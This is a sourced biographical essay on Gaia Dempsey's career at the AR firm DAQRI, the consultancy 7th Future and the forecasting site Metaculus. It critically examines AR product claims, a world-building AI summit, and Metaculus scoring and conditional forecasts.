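# Gaia Dempsey's career: DAQRI, 7th Future, Metaculus and after

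## Co-founding the augmented reality company DAQRI, 2010 to about 2018

Gaia Dempsey co-founded DAQRI, a Los Angeles augmented reality company, in 2010. After leaving it, she founded 7th Future, a consultancy on emerging technology, and from 2020 to April 2024 she led Metaculus, a website where people give probabilities for future events and earn scores for their accuracy. She spent roughly seven years at DAQRI, longer than at either of the other two. DAQRI took in about $300 million, built a $15,000 helmet for industrial workers and closed in 2019, after Dempsey had left.

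Augmented reality (AR) lays computer graphics over a person's view of the real world, whereas virtual reality replaces that view. A phone can add a 3D object to the live picture from its camera, and a headset can project one onto a clear visor or lens. The device has to keep tracking its position and direction, or the graphic drifts off the object it labels. DAQRI tried AR first on phones and then on its own headsets.

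According to The Org's *Gaia Dempsey*, an undated career profile, Dempsey attended Scripps College from 2005 to 2007 and New York University from 2007 to 2009, where she earned a bachelor's degree and studied comparative literature, urban design and architecture. The profile also lists work as a writer for Opportunity Green, a sustainable business conference. Before DAQRI she co-founded Demeter Interactive, a digital marketing and communications firm whose clients, according to her site, fianxu.co, were tech startups and companies focused on sustainability.

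### Founders and first products

Accounts of who founded DAQRI differ. The longest list of founders consists of Dempsey, Brian Mullins, who was chief executive until 2017, and Philip Tolk, who later went to court over the company's sale. Mullins called himself "the founder" in his testimony to a US Senate committee (*Testimony of Brian Mullins, CEO of DAQRI*, 2016), and a 2015 press release called him "founder" and Dempsey "co-founder". The different titles may mean only that the idea was his. In The Next Web's *DAQRI and the playful future of augmented reality* (2013), Mullins traced the company to the release of the iPhone 4, the first phone he thought had enough computing power and a good enough camera for augmented reality.

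DAQRI's first product, in 2011, was a publishing platform. Customers attached a 3D model or video to a QR code, and anyone who scanned the printed code with DAQRI's app saw the content overlaid on their phone's camera view. In Augmented Legality's *Brian Mullins of daqri* (2011), an interview on a law blog, Mullins explained that DAQRI chose QR codes because businesses already printed them on packaging and phone owners already knew to scan them. QR codes were harder for software to find than most AR markers of the time, because they have fine detail instead of thick black lines. Mullins blamed hardware for holding the field back and expected affordable headsets, comfortable enough to wear all day, within two years.

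The platform was meant to be a YouTube for AR, with the public supplying the content. Mullins soon found that the public barely knew what AR was, and the company switched to selling design tools to professionals, with some success. The Next Web counted more than 1,000 AR campaigns with the printing company Quad/Graphics, for clients including Target, Maxim and Lego. The app Anatomy 4D, which showed the systems of the human body rising from a printed poster, had over 300,000 downloads. A partnership with Crayola turned colouring-book pages into 3D objects.

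Dempsey was already promoting the technology publicly. An event page for a 2013 demonstration, UCLA Game Lab's *daqri* (2013), quotes her calling AR "as broad and powerful a concept as the idea of connectivity", with potential uses everywhere she looked. DAQRI ran a Kickstarter crowdfunding campaign for Elements 4D, a set of wooden blocks that turned into chemical elements on a phone's screen and reacted when a child put two together. Fewer than 200 people backed it, according to a 2020 account of the company by the technology news site Protocol, which interviewed more than ten former employees. (Protocol dates the campaign to 2014, but The Next Web reported its launch in July 2013.) The campaign met its target, but executives concluded that they were years too early for consumers.

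In May 2013 the original corporation transferred its assets to a new company, Daqri LLC, backed by Tarsadia Investments, a private equity company in Southern California. Tolk's lawsuit concerned this deal. In the *Tentative Statement of Decision on Motion for Judgment* (Cowan, 2023), the judge found that the original corporation was insolvent and that about $5 million was a fair price. A month after the transfer, DAQRI announced that it had raised $15 million.

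Former employees told Protocol that Tarsadia had bought the company outright and that the executives had effectively become middle managers reporting to the investor. "None of the employees really owned any part of the company," one of them said. If they are right, Dempsey's title of "co-founder" reflects her part in starting DAQRI, but we can infer little from it about her power over the company that built the helmet.

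### The Smart Helmet

DAQRI announced the Smart Helmet in September 2014. It was a hard hat with a clear visor, a built-in computer, cameras and sensors. The helmet tracked its position by visual inertial odometry, in which software compares successive camera images with readings from motion sensors to estimate how the wearer's head has moved. A printed marker or another known visual target then tied the graphics to a particular machine. A projector at the side of the helmet could display a schematic and repair instructions on the lower part of the visor, and a maintenance engineer could work through them by gaze or voice, with both hands free.

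In July 2015, the construction trade magazine BIM+ reported that the helmet also had a thermal camera that showed whether a tool was too hot to touch, and a laser-based depth camera that captured images through smoke or in the dark. Four ordinary cameras, two at the front and two at the rear, recorded the surroundings for colleagues elsewhere. DAQRI designed the battery to last a 12-hour shift. Domus' *Daqri smart helmet* (2017) also described 3D thermal maps of equipment, for use in inspections.

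DAQRI made large claims for its technology. A spokeswoman told BIM+ that a Boeing engineer, speaking at a DAQRI event, had reported 94% fewer errors and a 30% gain in time efficiency in a trial where workers used the headset. This is weak evidence, because it is a vendor's retelling of a customer's talk and doesn't include how many workers took part or what they were building. Four years before it closed, DAQRI also predicted that AR would be the standard interface on construction sites worldwide within ten years.

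DAQRI said in 2015 that it was running pilots in oil and gas, power and water, transportation, shipbuilding and aerospace. Siemens and Hyperloop placed orders, and Siemens was still expanding its tests in July 2017. DAQRI also pitched the helmet to the US Navy.

Protocol's interviewees said the helmet's features were part of the problem in the field. The thermal camera was a good selling point, but workers often wanted something much simpler, such as a view of what was behind them, and some found the equipment alienating. One employee who had worked on the project said the company "received pushback for the same exact thing that gave us orders". DAQRI switched the operating system from Android to Linux shortly before the helmet was due to ship in 2016, and it struggled to get the safety certifications that industrial sites require. A former senior employee said the company never finished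 the helmet for deployment at scale. Another said, "None of it was real." These sources were anonymous, and some had been laid off, but the certification problem is specific enough to take seriously, and it would have prevented wide use however good the graphics were.

### What Dempsey ran

The Org lists four posts for Dempsey besides co-founder: vice president of marketing, vice president of business operations, vice president of DAQRI Labs and managing director of DAQRI International. It gives no dates, but other sources partly establish the order. She was managing director by June 2015 and still had that title in September. The biography on fianxu.co, written while she worked at DAQRI Labs, places the marketing post earlier and credits her with overseeing the helmet's launch, which suggests that she ran marketing around 2014. The same biography mentions an award from mid-2016, so she held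 the Labs post in 2016 or 2017. The sources leave the date of the business operations post unclear.

The Dublin office is the part of DAQRI most clearly attributable to Dempsey. Ireland's Department of Jobs, Enterprise & Innovation announced its opening in June 2015, in *Leading US Tech Company DAQRI opens European Headquarters in Dublins Silicon Docks*. The office had state support through IDA Ireland, the agency that seeks foreign investment, and DAQRI planned to hire 30 people for a software and hardware development centre there. Dempsey said in the announcement that European customers in aerospace, energy, manufacturing and construction, some of them based in Ireland, had shown strong interest, and that the company was working with Irish academics to define research programmes. DAQRI marked the opening with a two-day hackathon at Dublin City University, with Dempsey on the judging panel.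 More than 100 developers had signed up to build apps for the company's helmet. It is unclear how many of the 30 posts DAQRI filled.

Her work in Ireland also earned her a place on *Irish America* magazine's first *Top 50 Power Women* list (2016), which featured Irish and Irish American women from business, politics, the media and other fields.

Dempsey regularly spoke in public for the company in this period. At the 2015 Inspirefest conference, she argued that AR could make visible the "internet of things", the growing number of machines with built-in sensors and network connections. Such devices usually have no screen, and AR could give each one a digital interface that appears when a person looks at it. Silicon Republic reported her example of a technician repairing a wind turbine, who needs instructions but has no hand free to hold them. A few months later, she made a broader case for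 AR in a video for the Future of Storytelling Summit. Engadget's *Augmented reality expert explains how AR will help humanity* (2015) summarized her argument as saying that AR could fundamentally change how people learn and experience the world, and judged it a strong case that the technology was more than hype.

The turbine example is a good description of what AR is useful for, but it was a poor forecast for DAQRI's own product. A technician at the top of a turbine needs certified safety equipment, and the helmet stalled at certification.

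Her work in her other two documented jobs is harder to separate from the company's. At DAQRI Labs she was responsible for turning research into products, developing partnerships and supporting mergers and acquisitions. DAQRI bought four companies in 2015 and 2016: Melon, which made a headband for reading brain activity; ARToolworks, an AR software firm; 1066 Labs, a headset manufacturer; and Two Trees Photonics, a British developer of holographic displays. Protocol called this a spending spree that left about 400 employees from different corporate cultures spread over six offices. The biography on fianxu.co does not name the deals Dempsey worked on.

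Marketing is the more delicate case, because former employees described it to Protocol as a core part of the business. DAQRI regularly released polished videos, including one of a man wearing the helmet with a jet suit, and employees said the promotion was partly meant to impress Tarsadia. "It absolutely was showmanship," said one. Protocol does not mention Dempsey, and without dates for her time as head of marketing, it is impossible to say how much of this was her doing. She did oversee the launch of the helmet, though, and DAQRI made promises at the launch that it did not fulfill with the product.

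### Departure and closure

The decline began in early 2017. Business Insider's *A virtual reality company that raised $132 million is laying off staff* reported about 60 job losses in California, with more expected in Britain, and said DAQRI was struggling to perfect and launch some of its promised products. The company said the cuts affected a "small fraction" of staff. Display Daily's *Daqri recruits but lays off too* put the cuts at around 80 of 330 people, nearly a quarter.

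Published funding totals from this time contradict each other. Business Insider reported that DAQRI had raised $132 million by early 2017 and was seeking another $200 million. Later reports gave a total of $275 million, of which $260 million supposedly came in a single round in 2017. Since nearly all the money came steadily from one owner, reporters may have counted the instalments differently. Protocol's sources put the final figure at about $300 million.

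In October 2017 Roy Ashok, the chief product officer, replaced Mullins as chief executive. Next Reality's *DAQRI Focused on Growth as It Promotes Former Qualcomm Exec to CEO* reported that Mullins would stay on as an adviser and board member, but Protocol later wrote that the company had forced him out. DAQRI replaced the helmet with a simpler product, the Smart Glasses, which connected to a small computer worn on the body. The headset news site Road to VR reported in November that they were shipping. They cost $5,000, a third of the helmet's price but more than the $3,000 Microsoft charged for its rival headset, HoloLens, at launch.

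Dempsey announced her departure at the start of December 2017, two months after the change of chief executive. Her last working day may have been somewhat later, but she had left by January 2019, when the Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019), a set of biographies for a conference in Puerto Rico, introduced her as founder and chief executive of 7th Future. Some profiles are out of date. *Gaia Dempsey*, on the website of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, links to a talk she gave in 2023 but still describes her as vice president of DAQRI Labs.

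Dempsey had left by the time DAQRI shut down. The company released Worksense, a set of workplace apps, in March 2018 and kept shrinking. In September 2019 it emailed customers that it would retire both the glasses and the apps by the end of the month. Road to VR's *Well-funded AR Headset Startup DAQRI is Shutting Down* quoted the email, in which DAQRI described an asset sale that would "begin the wind down of the company".

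Former employees gave Protocol several reasons for the failure: overspending encouraged by large cheques, a lack of direction, slowness to abandon projects, poor leadership, and an investor whose presence at executive retreats discouraged managers from talking frankly about problems. Mullins, Ashok and Tarsadia did not answer Protocol's requests for comment. DAQRI's management can't be the whole explanation, because its competitors were failing too. Engadget's *Another AR headset startup closes its doors* (2019) pointed to Meta, an AR startup unrelated to Facebook, which had raised $73 million and sold its assets earlier that year, and to Osterhout Design Group, which had spent $58 million. Neither had an owner like Tarsadia. AR headsets were hard to build, and few employers yet wanted them at those prices.

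Some of DAQRI's technology outlived the company. The Two Trees Photonics team had already become a separate company, Envisics, to work on AR for car windscreens. In late 2019 Snap, the maker of Snapchat, took over some of DAQRI's assets and about two dozen employees in Vienna. Snap did not disclose the price, but Protocol noted that the timing matched a $34 million acquisition in Snap's annual report.

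## Consulting and foresight work at 7th Future, 2018 to 2020

Far less is on record about 7th Future. Dempsey started it between announcing her departure from DAQRI and the Puerto Rico conference of January 2019. By its own description, printed in the Future of Life Institute's conference biographies, 7th Future "partners and co-invests with technology leaders and communities" to launch innovations with global impact, and is committed to openness and long-term thinking. "Co-invests" implies that the firm put its own money into projects, but no such investment is on record. The Org describes it more plainly as a "research consultancy" that promoted ethical uses of emerging technologies.

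Metaculus is the only client named in public sources. Dempsey also mentored for Unreasonable Group, a company that supports entrepreneurs working on social and environmental problems. According to its *Unreasonable Mentors*, she took part in the Unreasonable FUTURE programme in 2019 and has advised more than 15 of the group's companies. It is unclear which companies these were, or how many she advised while running 7th Future.

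According to the same profile, she built a network in AI safety and ethics, and the Puerto Rico conference is the earliest dated evidence of it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from powerful technologies, held the conference to discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across many fields as people do. The schedule in *Beneficial AGI 2019* (Gronlund, 2019) lists Dempsey on a 20-minute panel on 5 January called "Who or what should be in control?", with El Mahdi El Mhamdi of the Swiss university EPFL and Dorsa Sadigh of Stanford. The organisers built this set of panels around the questions that had most divided participants in a survey. Dempsey was a newcomer among specialists, having completed an online course in neural networks a year earlier.

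### The Augmented Intelligence Summit

Less than three months later, Dempsey helped to organise an AI event, the Augmented Intelligence Summit. It took place from 28 to 31 March 2019 at 1440 Multiversity, a retreat and conference centre in Scotts Valley, California. Her co-organisers were Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who had co-founded the Future of Life Institute and Metaculus; William Dolphin, chief executive of the healthcare technology company CueSquared; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur and board director of GeoSim Systems, which makes virtual models of cities.

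The organisers asked whether a group could inclusively develop a "collective, concrete, realistic vision of a positive AI future" that would be useful to policymakers, industry and researchers. In the Future of Life Institute's *Augmented Intelligence Summit*, they hypothesised that it could and said they had "designed an experiment to test it". UC Santa Cruz's event listing, *Augmented Intelligence Summit* (2019), used the same wording.

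Their method was world building, in which a group invents a fictional society in enough detail to work out how its parts would affect one another. Novelists and game designers use it to create settings. The organisers hoped that committing to one specific future would help participants notice problems they would miss when talking about AI in general. Aguirre and Ariel Conn, the Future of Life Institute's media director, took a training session in the technique beforehand (Kumar, 2019, *FLI January, 2019 Newsletter*). In February, Dempsey completed an online course in serious gaming, which uses games for purposes such as training.

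The Future of Life Institute's *Introduction to Earth 2045* (2019) briefed participants on the world they would work on and stressed that its assumptions were neither predictions nor necessarily goals. On Earth 2045, AGI exists, but no individual AI agent is far more intelligent than a human. The most powerful systems are large collections of AI tools under human control, one for each of three spheres of influence (American, European and Chinese). Together, these systems have a monopoly on nuclear weapons and prevent anyone from building a rival superintelligence. The world economy has grown tenfold since 2019. AI companies have promised to donate part of any very large profits to a trust in which every person on Earth owns one share, and the trust distributes the money, partly as a basic income. But automation has caused serious social problems, many species have died out, and attackers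 using AI have killed people.

The briefing also had a timeline that began with major US legislation on AI in 2021, included a treaty between the three AI powers in 2041 and ended in 2044, with the trust at 20% of world GDP. The organisers left several years blank for the participants to fill in.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AIS Program*, Dempsey gave the opening keynote on Thursday evening, a 25-minute talk called "Modeling, Simulation & Changing the Rules of the Game". Groups of five to seven then invented a character living on Earth in 2045 and imagined a day in that person's life. The exercise was partly an icebreaker, but it also made people think about the world as its inhabitants would before they tried to design it.

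On Friday morning, Aguirre introduced world building as a "Mechanical Turk" modelling process. The original Mechanical Turk was a supposed chess-playing machine from the 18th century with a person hidden inside, so he presumably meant that participants would do by hand what a computer simulation does. About 15 groups, which implies roughly 75 to 105 people, then each took one social system, such as healthcare, education, manufacturing or democratic processes. They described what that system would have to look like on Earth 2045, what would follow from it and how the world could have got there.

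These descriptions could easily contradict one another, since each group had worked alone. In the afternoon, everyone put them together, looked for agreements and conflicts, and tried to produce a single timeline. Allison Duettmann and Lou Viquerat of the Foresight Institute then led a stress test in which red teams attacked Earth 2045 and blue teams defended it.

Saturday's main exercise was a role-played simulation run by Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Participants played groups of people on Earth 2045 who pursued their own goals and reported whether they had succeeded, much like a quest in Dungeons & Dragons. Role play can expose outcomes that nobody designed, because players react to each other's moves. In the afternoon, people gave one-minute pitches for projects to move the real world towards the vision, and formed teams around those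 projects. The teams presented their work on Sunday morning.

The organisers do not appear to have published any results, so readers can't judge whether the hypothesis held. The summit ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but forbids them to reveal who said it or who else was there. This makes it hard to trace any idea from the summit to Dempsey or anyone else, but the rule did not prevent the organisers from releasing the combined timeline, the weaknesses the red teams found or a list of the projects.

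Even full results might have settled little, because the experiment was loosely designed. The organisers announced no standard for deciding whether a vision was "realistic", and no second group attempted the task by another method. The briefing also answered some of the hardest questions in advance, including whether people could keep control of AGI and whether its owners would share the wealth. If the participants did end up with a common and hopeful picture, much of it was already in their reading material. The summit's inclusiveness is just as hard to assess. People attended by invitation or application, and the organisers said it was for policy, research and business leaders. As a workshop, though, the summit was well designed, since each exercise gave people a new way to find faults in what they had just made.

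### Consulting for Metaculus

Aguirre's other organisation, Metaculus, became Dempsey's main documented client. Its founders recruited her in 2019, according to the notes to a podcast interview by Global Guessing, a site about forecasting. When Metaculus later announced her as chief executive, it said she had been part of the team for more than a year, first as an adviser and then as "prime mover on the pandemic project".

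Metaculus began asking questions about the new coronavirus in January 2020. On 2 April, site administrator greg-admin (2020) reported in *Metaculus Update* that the site had received more than 18,000 predictions on COVID-19 since late January. Metaculus had set up a separate site for its pandemic questions and was hiring question writers, developers, researchers and moderators. It was also partnering with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security on hosting questions, and with the COVID-19 Forecasting Project at Oxford, which planned to use Metaculus's forecasts in its public simulations of the epidemic.

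A Metaculus dashboard gathered the most important forecasts. They covered infections and deaths, the arrival of a vaccine, the end of lockdowns in various places, the usefulness of several antiviral drugs and the number of infected members of the US Congress. Metaculus also ran tournaments, which Sempere (2020) listed that April in *Forecasting Newsletter*. One was on vaccine research. In another, Metaculus users and infectious disease experts were asked the same short set of questions each week, so that Metaculus could compare the two groups. The users had 30 hours to answer.

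We can't tell which of these projects were Dempsey's idea. "Prime mover" suggests that she drove this work, but the surviving announcements don't separate her contributions from other people's.

### The argument for probabilities

On 13 May 2020, Dempsey, Aguirre and Gregory Laughlin, another co-founder of Metaculus, argued for this kind of forecasting in *Prediction Tools Can Save Lives in the COVID-19 Crisis*, an opinion piece in Scientific American. Dempsey's byline disclosed her interest, identifying her as the founder of 7th Future and a consultant to Metaculus. Parts of the piece repeated the 2 April announcement almost word for word, including the figure of 18,000 predictions, which was nearly six weeks old by then.

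The article began with the problem that successful prevention is hard to notice. Programmers fixed the Y2K bug before 2000, and little went wrong, which left the false impression that there had never been a threat. To decide whether to act, officials need an accurate picture of what would happen with and without the intervention.

Dempsey and her co-authors argued that such a picture has to be given in probabilities, because a plain yes or no is rarely useful. For example, if a hospital can spend $1 million on preparations that would save it $20 million in a pandemic, the spending pays off on average when the chance of a pandemic is above 5%. A forecaster who puts the chance at 2% and one who puts it at 20% would both answer "no" if asked whether a pandemic is coming, but the hospital should prepare if the second is right.

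The article also argued against leaving prediction to "pundits, analysts and the credentialed". It said that combining many people's forecasts tends to improve accuracy, especially when giving more weight to people with expertise and good track records. It cited Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting* for the claim that forecasting is a skill people can improve with practice and feedback.

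There was already some evidence that crowds could forecast poorly in a fast-moving epidemic. Two weeks earlier, Sempere had noted that forecasters on Good Judgment Open, one of the platforms the article recommended, did not foresee a surge in US testing until the day before. Most of them, including some with excellent records, had extended the previous week's trend in a straight line.

The article's main example was a Metaculus forecast of total COVID-19 infections worldwide. The median was 622 million, with a 25% chance of fewer than 210 million (about 3% of the world's population) and a 25% chance of more than 1.6 billion (about 20%). A single figure of 622 million would have hidden this uncertainty, and a government that planned for that number alone would have been unprepared for more than twice as many infections.

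Scientific American did not give readers the question's exact terms, such as the date by which the infections had to occur. The figures fit one Metaculus question, *How many infections of SARS-CoV-2 (novel coronavirus) will be estimated to have...* (2020), in which a user called Tamay asked for the worldwide total before 2021. It opened on 20 March 2020 and closed on 2 November. The dashboard showed a forecast on the same subject and defined the total as the one "as estimated in the year 2021", including infections that no test had detected. The other obvious candidate, Jgalt's *How many infections of COVID-19 will be estimated to have occurred before 2021?* (2020), closed in March and had an upper limit of 1 billion, so it could not have shown a 25% chance of more than 1.6 billion in May.

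Metaculus resolved Tamay's question in January 2022 at about 1.22 billion infections. If this was the question in the article, the outcome was almost twice the median but inside the middle range. *Estimates of global SARS-CoV-2 infection exposure, infection morbidity, and infection mortality rates* (2021) separately estimated that 12.56% of the world's population had caught the virus by the end of 2020. That is just under 1 billion people, which is also inside the range. The result is respectable but weak evidence of skill, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's middle range should contain the outcome only half the time. Metaculus lists the median when the question closed as 620 million, which had barely moved although forecasters had watched the pandemic for nearly six months longer.

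The missing terms matter because the article used "infections" and "cases" interchangeably. The case counts in the news in 2020 included only infections confirmed by a test. Metaculus had a separate question on those, isinlor's *How many infections of COVID-19 confirmed by testing will be reported before 2021?* (2020), which resolved at about 81 million, one-fifteenth of the estimated total. A reader who compared the article's graph with official case counts at the end of the year would have wrongly concluded that the forecasters had been far too pessimistic.

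The example also falls short of the article's own standard, under which officials need a picture of the world with an intervention and another without it. The graph mixed futures in which governments imposed strict lockdowns with futures in which they did not. It could help a health ministry decide how many ventilators to buy, but the ministry would have needed separate forecasts with and without a lockdown to decide whether to impose one.

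## Leading Metaculus, 2020 to 2024

Dempsey became chief executive of Metaculus in mid-2020, probably in June. Only The Org gives a month, and the announcement on Metaculus's site is undated. June fits the other evidence, since she was still a consultant in mid-May 2020 and by that summer could have been on the team for more than a year, as Metaculus said she had.

The board president, who wrote the announcement and stayed on after Dempsey's appointment, expected Metaculus to move faster and in new directions under her. The founders would remain "centrally involved", so she did not have full control. According to the show notes for her Global Guessing interview, she connected the job to her years in augmented reality through the idea of "human augmentation". The parallel is presumably that a forecasting site adds other people's judgement to what a person believes, much as a headset adds information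 to what they see.

The Org also lists her as an Innovation Fellow at Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation co-founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. It gives no dates but places the fellowship after the founding of 7th Future. It is unclear what she worked on there.

### How Metaculus works

Whoever writes a Metaculus question must define the event and the deadline precisely enough for readers to agree afterwards on whether it happened. Metaculus compares these terms to a legal contract. Any user can propose a question, moderators choose and edit the proposals, and only administrators can declare the outcome. If the facts stay unclear, or the question rested on a false assumption, administrators cancel it and nobody gets a score.

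Forecasters give a probability for a yes-or-no question, or a probability curve for a number or a date, and they can revise it until the question closes. Metaculus combines their answers into the Community Prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Because it is a median, one absurd forecast barely moves it. In Dempsey's time the site also computed the Metaculus Prediction, an aggregate that gave more weight to people with good track records.

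The scoring rule has to make honesty pay. Suppose a forecaster's score were simply the probability they had given to the actual outcome. Someone who thought an event was 80% likely would expect 0.68 points from saying so (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but 0.8 points from saying 100%. Metaculus avoids rewarding this kind of exaggeration by using logarithms. Its baseline score for yes-or-no questions, introduced in late 2023, is:

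100 × (log₂ p + 1)

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 50% always scores zero, because log₂ 0.5 is −1. A forecast of 80% scores about 68 points if the event happens and about −132 if it doesn't, because the forecaster then gave only 20% to the actual outcome.

A forecaster who believes the 80% can therefore expect 0.8 × 68 − 0.2 × 132, or about 28 points. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows that if the same person exaggerates, the expected score drops to 21 for a forecast of 90% and to −34 for 99%, because the occasional miss loses so many points. Metaculus averages the score over the life of the question, so a good forecast earns more the earlier it is made.

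A second score, the peer score, compares each forecaster with everyone else on the same question. For most of Dempsey's tenure, the site used an older points system that mixed the two comparisons. Metaculus said it changed the system to recognise both people who research a few questions deeply and people who forecast on many.

### Mission, charter and money

In May 2022 Dempsey announced a formal mission for Metaculus, to "build epistemic infrastructure" so that people everywhere could understand and predict the world's most important challenges. She used the term to mean shared tools that help people form accurate beliefs. The company was also growing, and advertised for a chief of staff, a chief technology officer, a head of AI forecasting and an analyst to manage projects for government partners, among other roles.

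That September she reported that the site had collected more than a million predictions on over 6,000 questions. In the same post, she announced that Metaculus had become a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose charter commits it to stated public purposes. The new charter contained three commitments:

- to foster the growth and learning of the forecasting and forecasting research communities
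- to support organisations that serve the public good by informing their decisions
- to increase public access to forecasts of public interest

Metaculus promised to report on these three every year. None has a measurable target, so it would be hard to show that the company had broken any of them.

The post listed four areas of focus: biosecurity, nuclear security, climate change and AI. Only AI got its own team at that point. Dempsey promoted Lawrence Phillips, a machine learning engineer, to lead it and opened three more positions. According to the Metaculus job advert, the team would write questions, run tournaments, build quantitative models of AI progress and share the results with researchers and decision makers.

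Dempsey called navigating the future of "transformative AI" one of the most important challenges of our time, and wrote that AI development "promises both enormous risks and opportunities for society". In the post, she did not list the risks, estimate their probabilities or say when she expected transformative AI.

Most of Metaculus's documented funding came through Open Philanthropy, which recommended $5.5 million in May 2022 (Good Ventures, *Metaculus — Platform Development*, 2022) and another $3 million in April 2023 (Good Ventures, *Metaculus — Platform Development (2023)*, 2023). A third grant of $2.75 million (Open Philanthropy, *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)*, 2024) came in April 2024, the month Dempsey stepped down, bringing the total to $11.25 million.

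Open Philanthropy justified the first grant partly by the need to plan for extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens, and both subjects were among the focus areas Dempsey announced four months later. Metaculus had already been forecasting both for years, and Prieto (2023) noted in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* that Open Philanthropy had commissioned a set of AI forecasts from it in 2019, so the overlap does not show that the funder set the agenda. But a company with one dominant funder has good reason to work on what that funder cares about.

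### Professional forecasters and the year 2122

Metaculus also began using a team of Pro Forecasters in 2022. To qualify, a forecaster had to score in the top 2% of users, have forecast on at least 75 resolved questions, have a year's experience, cover several subjects and have a history of explaining their forecasts. The history of explanations matters because forecasters in public tournaments have a reason to keep their best arguments to themselves.

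The Pros' first big project was a set of forecasts on 30 measures of human progress from Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run global statistics. The FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, paid for it. The measures included carbon emissions, nuclear warheads, chickens slaughtered for meat and the computation used to train AI. Forecasters estimated each measure's value in 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. Nearly 20 Pros worked on 20 of the measures, and the public could forecast all 30 for a share of $20,000 in prizes.

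In its report on the project, Metaculus described a world in 2122 with a population of about 8 or 9 billion, much longer lives, cheap energy and goods that cost almost nothing. Nobody can check most of this for a century, so the usual reason to trust Metaculus, that it scores forecasts against outcomes, doesn't apply. Metaculus paid for accuracy only on the 2023 and 2025 questions, and gave prizes for comments on the later ones. It acknowledged in the report that forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they look, and that Our World in Data wanted to know whether such numbers came from calculation, extrapolation or intuition. For the later dates, the comments are probably more useful than the median forecasts, since readers can examine the reasoning.

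### Her case for forecasting in public policy

Dempsey made her fullest argument for Metaculus in an interview with the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy non-profit. The interview appeared a few weeks before FAS and Metaculus launched a climate forecasting tournament in January 2023.

In FAS's *Prepping for the Climate Tipping Points Tournament with Metaculus' Gaia Dempsey*, she based her case for Metaculus on the scientific method. People should trust a theory more when it correctly predicts an experiment's result, and Metaculus applies the same test to claims about society. It rewards analysts for accuracy, whatever their job title. The pandemic article made the same case, but here she also explained why the crowd's forecast should be good. Metaculus combines "statistically independent forecasts", she said, and in the process "errors cancel each other out".

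Independence is a strong assumption, because forecasters read the same news and often reason in the same way, as the Good Judgment Open users did when they missed the surge in US testing. If each forecaster is typically wrong by 10 percentage points and their errors are independent, averaging 100 forecasts cuts the typical error to 1 point. If the errors have a correlation of just 0.25, it falls only to about 5 points, and adding thousands more forecasters barely reduces it further.

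Forecasters can also see each other's answers. Metaculus hides the Community Prediction when a question opens but later displays it, and acknowledges in its scoring FAQ that people could get decent scores by copying it. Copied forecasts increase the number of participants without adding information.

Metaculus partly addressed this problem in the first round of the climate tournament by hiding the community's median for a month and giving extra weight to participation in that period. Philipp Schoenegger, one of the first Pros, told FAS in *(Mathematically) Predicting the Future with Professional Forecaster Philipp Schoenegger* that he had entered all his forecasts on the first day so that other people's wouldn't sway him. Sharing information can also help, because a forecaster who reads a good argument in the comments may correct a mistake. The crowd's forecast can beat those of most of its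 members without full independence, but it won't keep improving just because the crowd gets bigger.

Dempsey's other safeguard was weighting forecasts by the forecaster's track record, which she described as "quantitatively controlling for cognitive biases". Judging by Metaculus's own figures, the weighting seems to have made very little difference. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. On questions that resolved in 2021, the weighted aggregate scored 0.107 and the plain Community Prediction 0.108. Metaculus retired the weighted version in November 2024, after Dempsey had left. Schoenegger doubted that anyone yet knew whether his own 18-month record predicted future skill.

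### Conditional forecasts and the climate tournament

The Climate Tipping Points Tournament was meant to supply what the pandemic article had lacked, paired forecasts with and without a policy. It covered zero-emission vehicles in the United States, and FAS hoped to find policies that would push sales past the point where growth sustained itself. "Conditional forecasts give you the delta", Dempsey said, meaning the difference between taking an action and not taking it. She expected the method to make the relative value of different policies "unmistakably clear".

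On Metaculus, a conditional forecast usually joins two yes-or-no questions, a parent and a child. Forecasters give one probability for the child if the parent resolves yes and another if it resolves no. Once the parent resolves, Metaculus cancels the forecast for the case that didn't occur and scores the other. Metaculus announced the format as a step towards measuring the impact of events and policy decisions.

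However, the difference between the two forecasts need not be the policy's effect. Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* gives the example of a climate treaty that has no effect on emissions. If emissions rise, the weather gets frightening and voters demand action, so the treaty is more likely to pass in a world with high emissions. An accurate forecaster would predict higher emissions with the treaty than without it, and someone reading the forecasts might conclude that the treaty raised emissions. Dynomight was writing about betting markets, but a scoring rule creates the same incentive. Forecasters are scored only on the case that comes true, so they do best by considering everything else that would probably be true in that case.

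One of the tournament's own questions, Metaculus' *Conditional on the number of states adopting ZEV mandates, what will be* (2023), shows the problem. Ten people forecast the zero-emission share of US vehicle sales in 2030, depending on how many states required such vehicles. The two medians were 50.1% and 29.3%, the higher one presumably for more mandates. States are more likely to adopt a mandate when batteries are cheap, chargers are common and voters already like electric cars, all of which would raise sales anyway. A policymaker who attributed the whole gap of 21 percentage points to mandates could therefore overestimate their effect.

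A simulation can isolate the policy's effect by changing one rule and holding the rest fixed. *Simulating Trump EV Policy Change Impacts* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, estimated that the 2025 US budget law alone would cut the electric share of new vehicles in 2030 from 48.0% to 39.4%. Ending tax credits, which that law did, had the largest effect of any single change modelled, larger than revoking the waiver that lets California and other states set stricter emissions standards. That waiver is the legal basis for state mandates, so the result suggests that the mandates' effect is well short of 21 points. The comparison is loose, because the forecasters were asking about a different number of mandates three years earlier and the simulation's results depend on its assumptions. Still, it suggests that much of the 21 points came from common causes.

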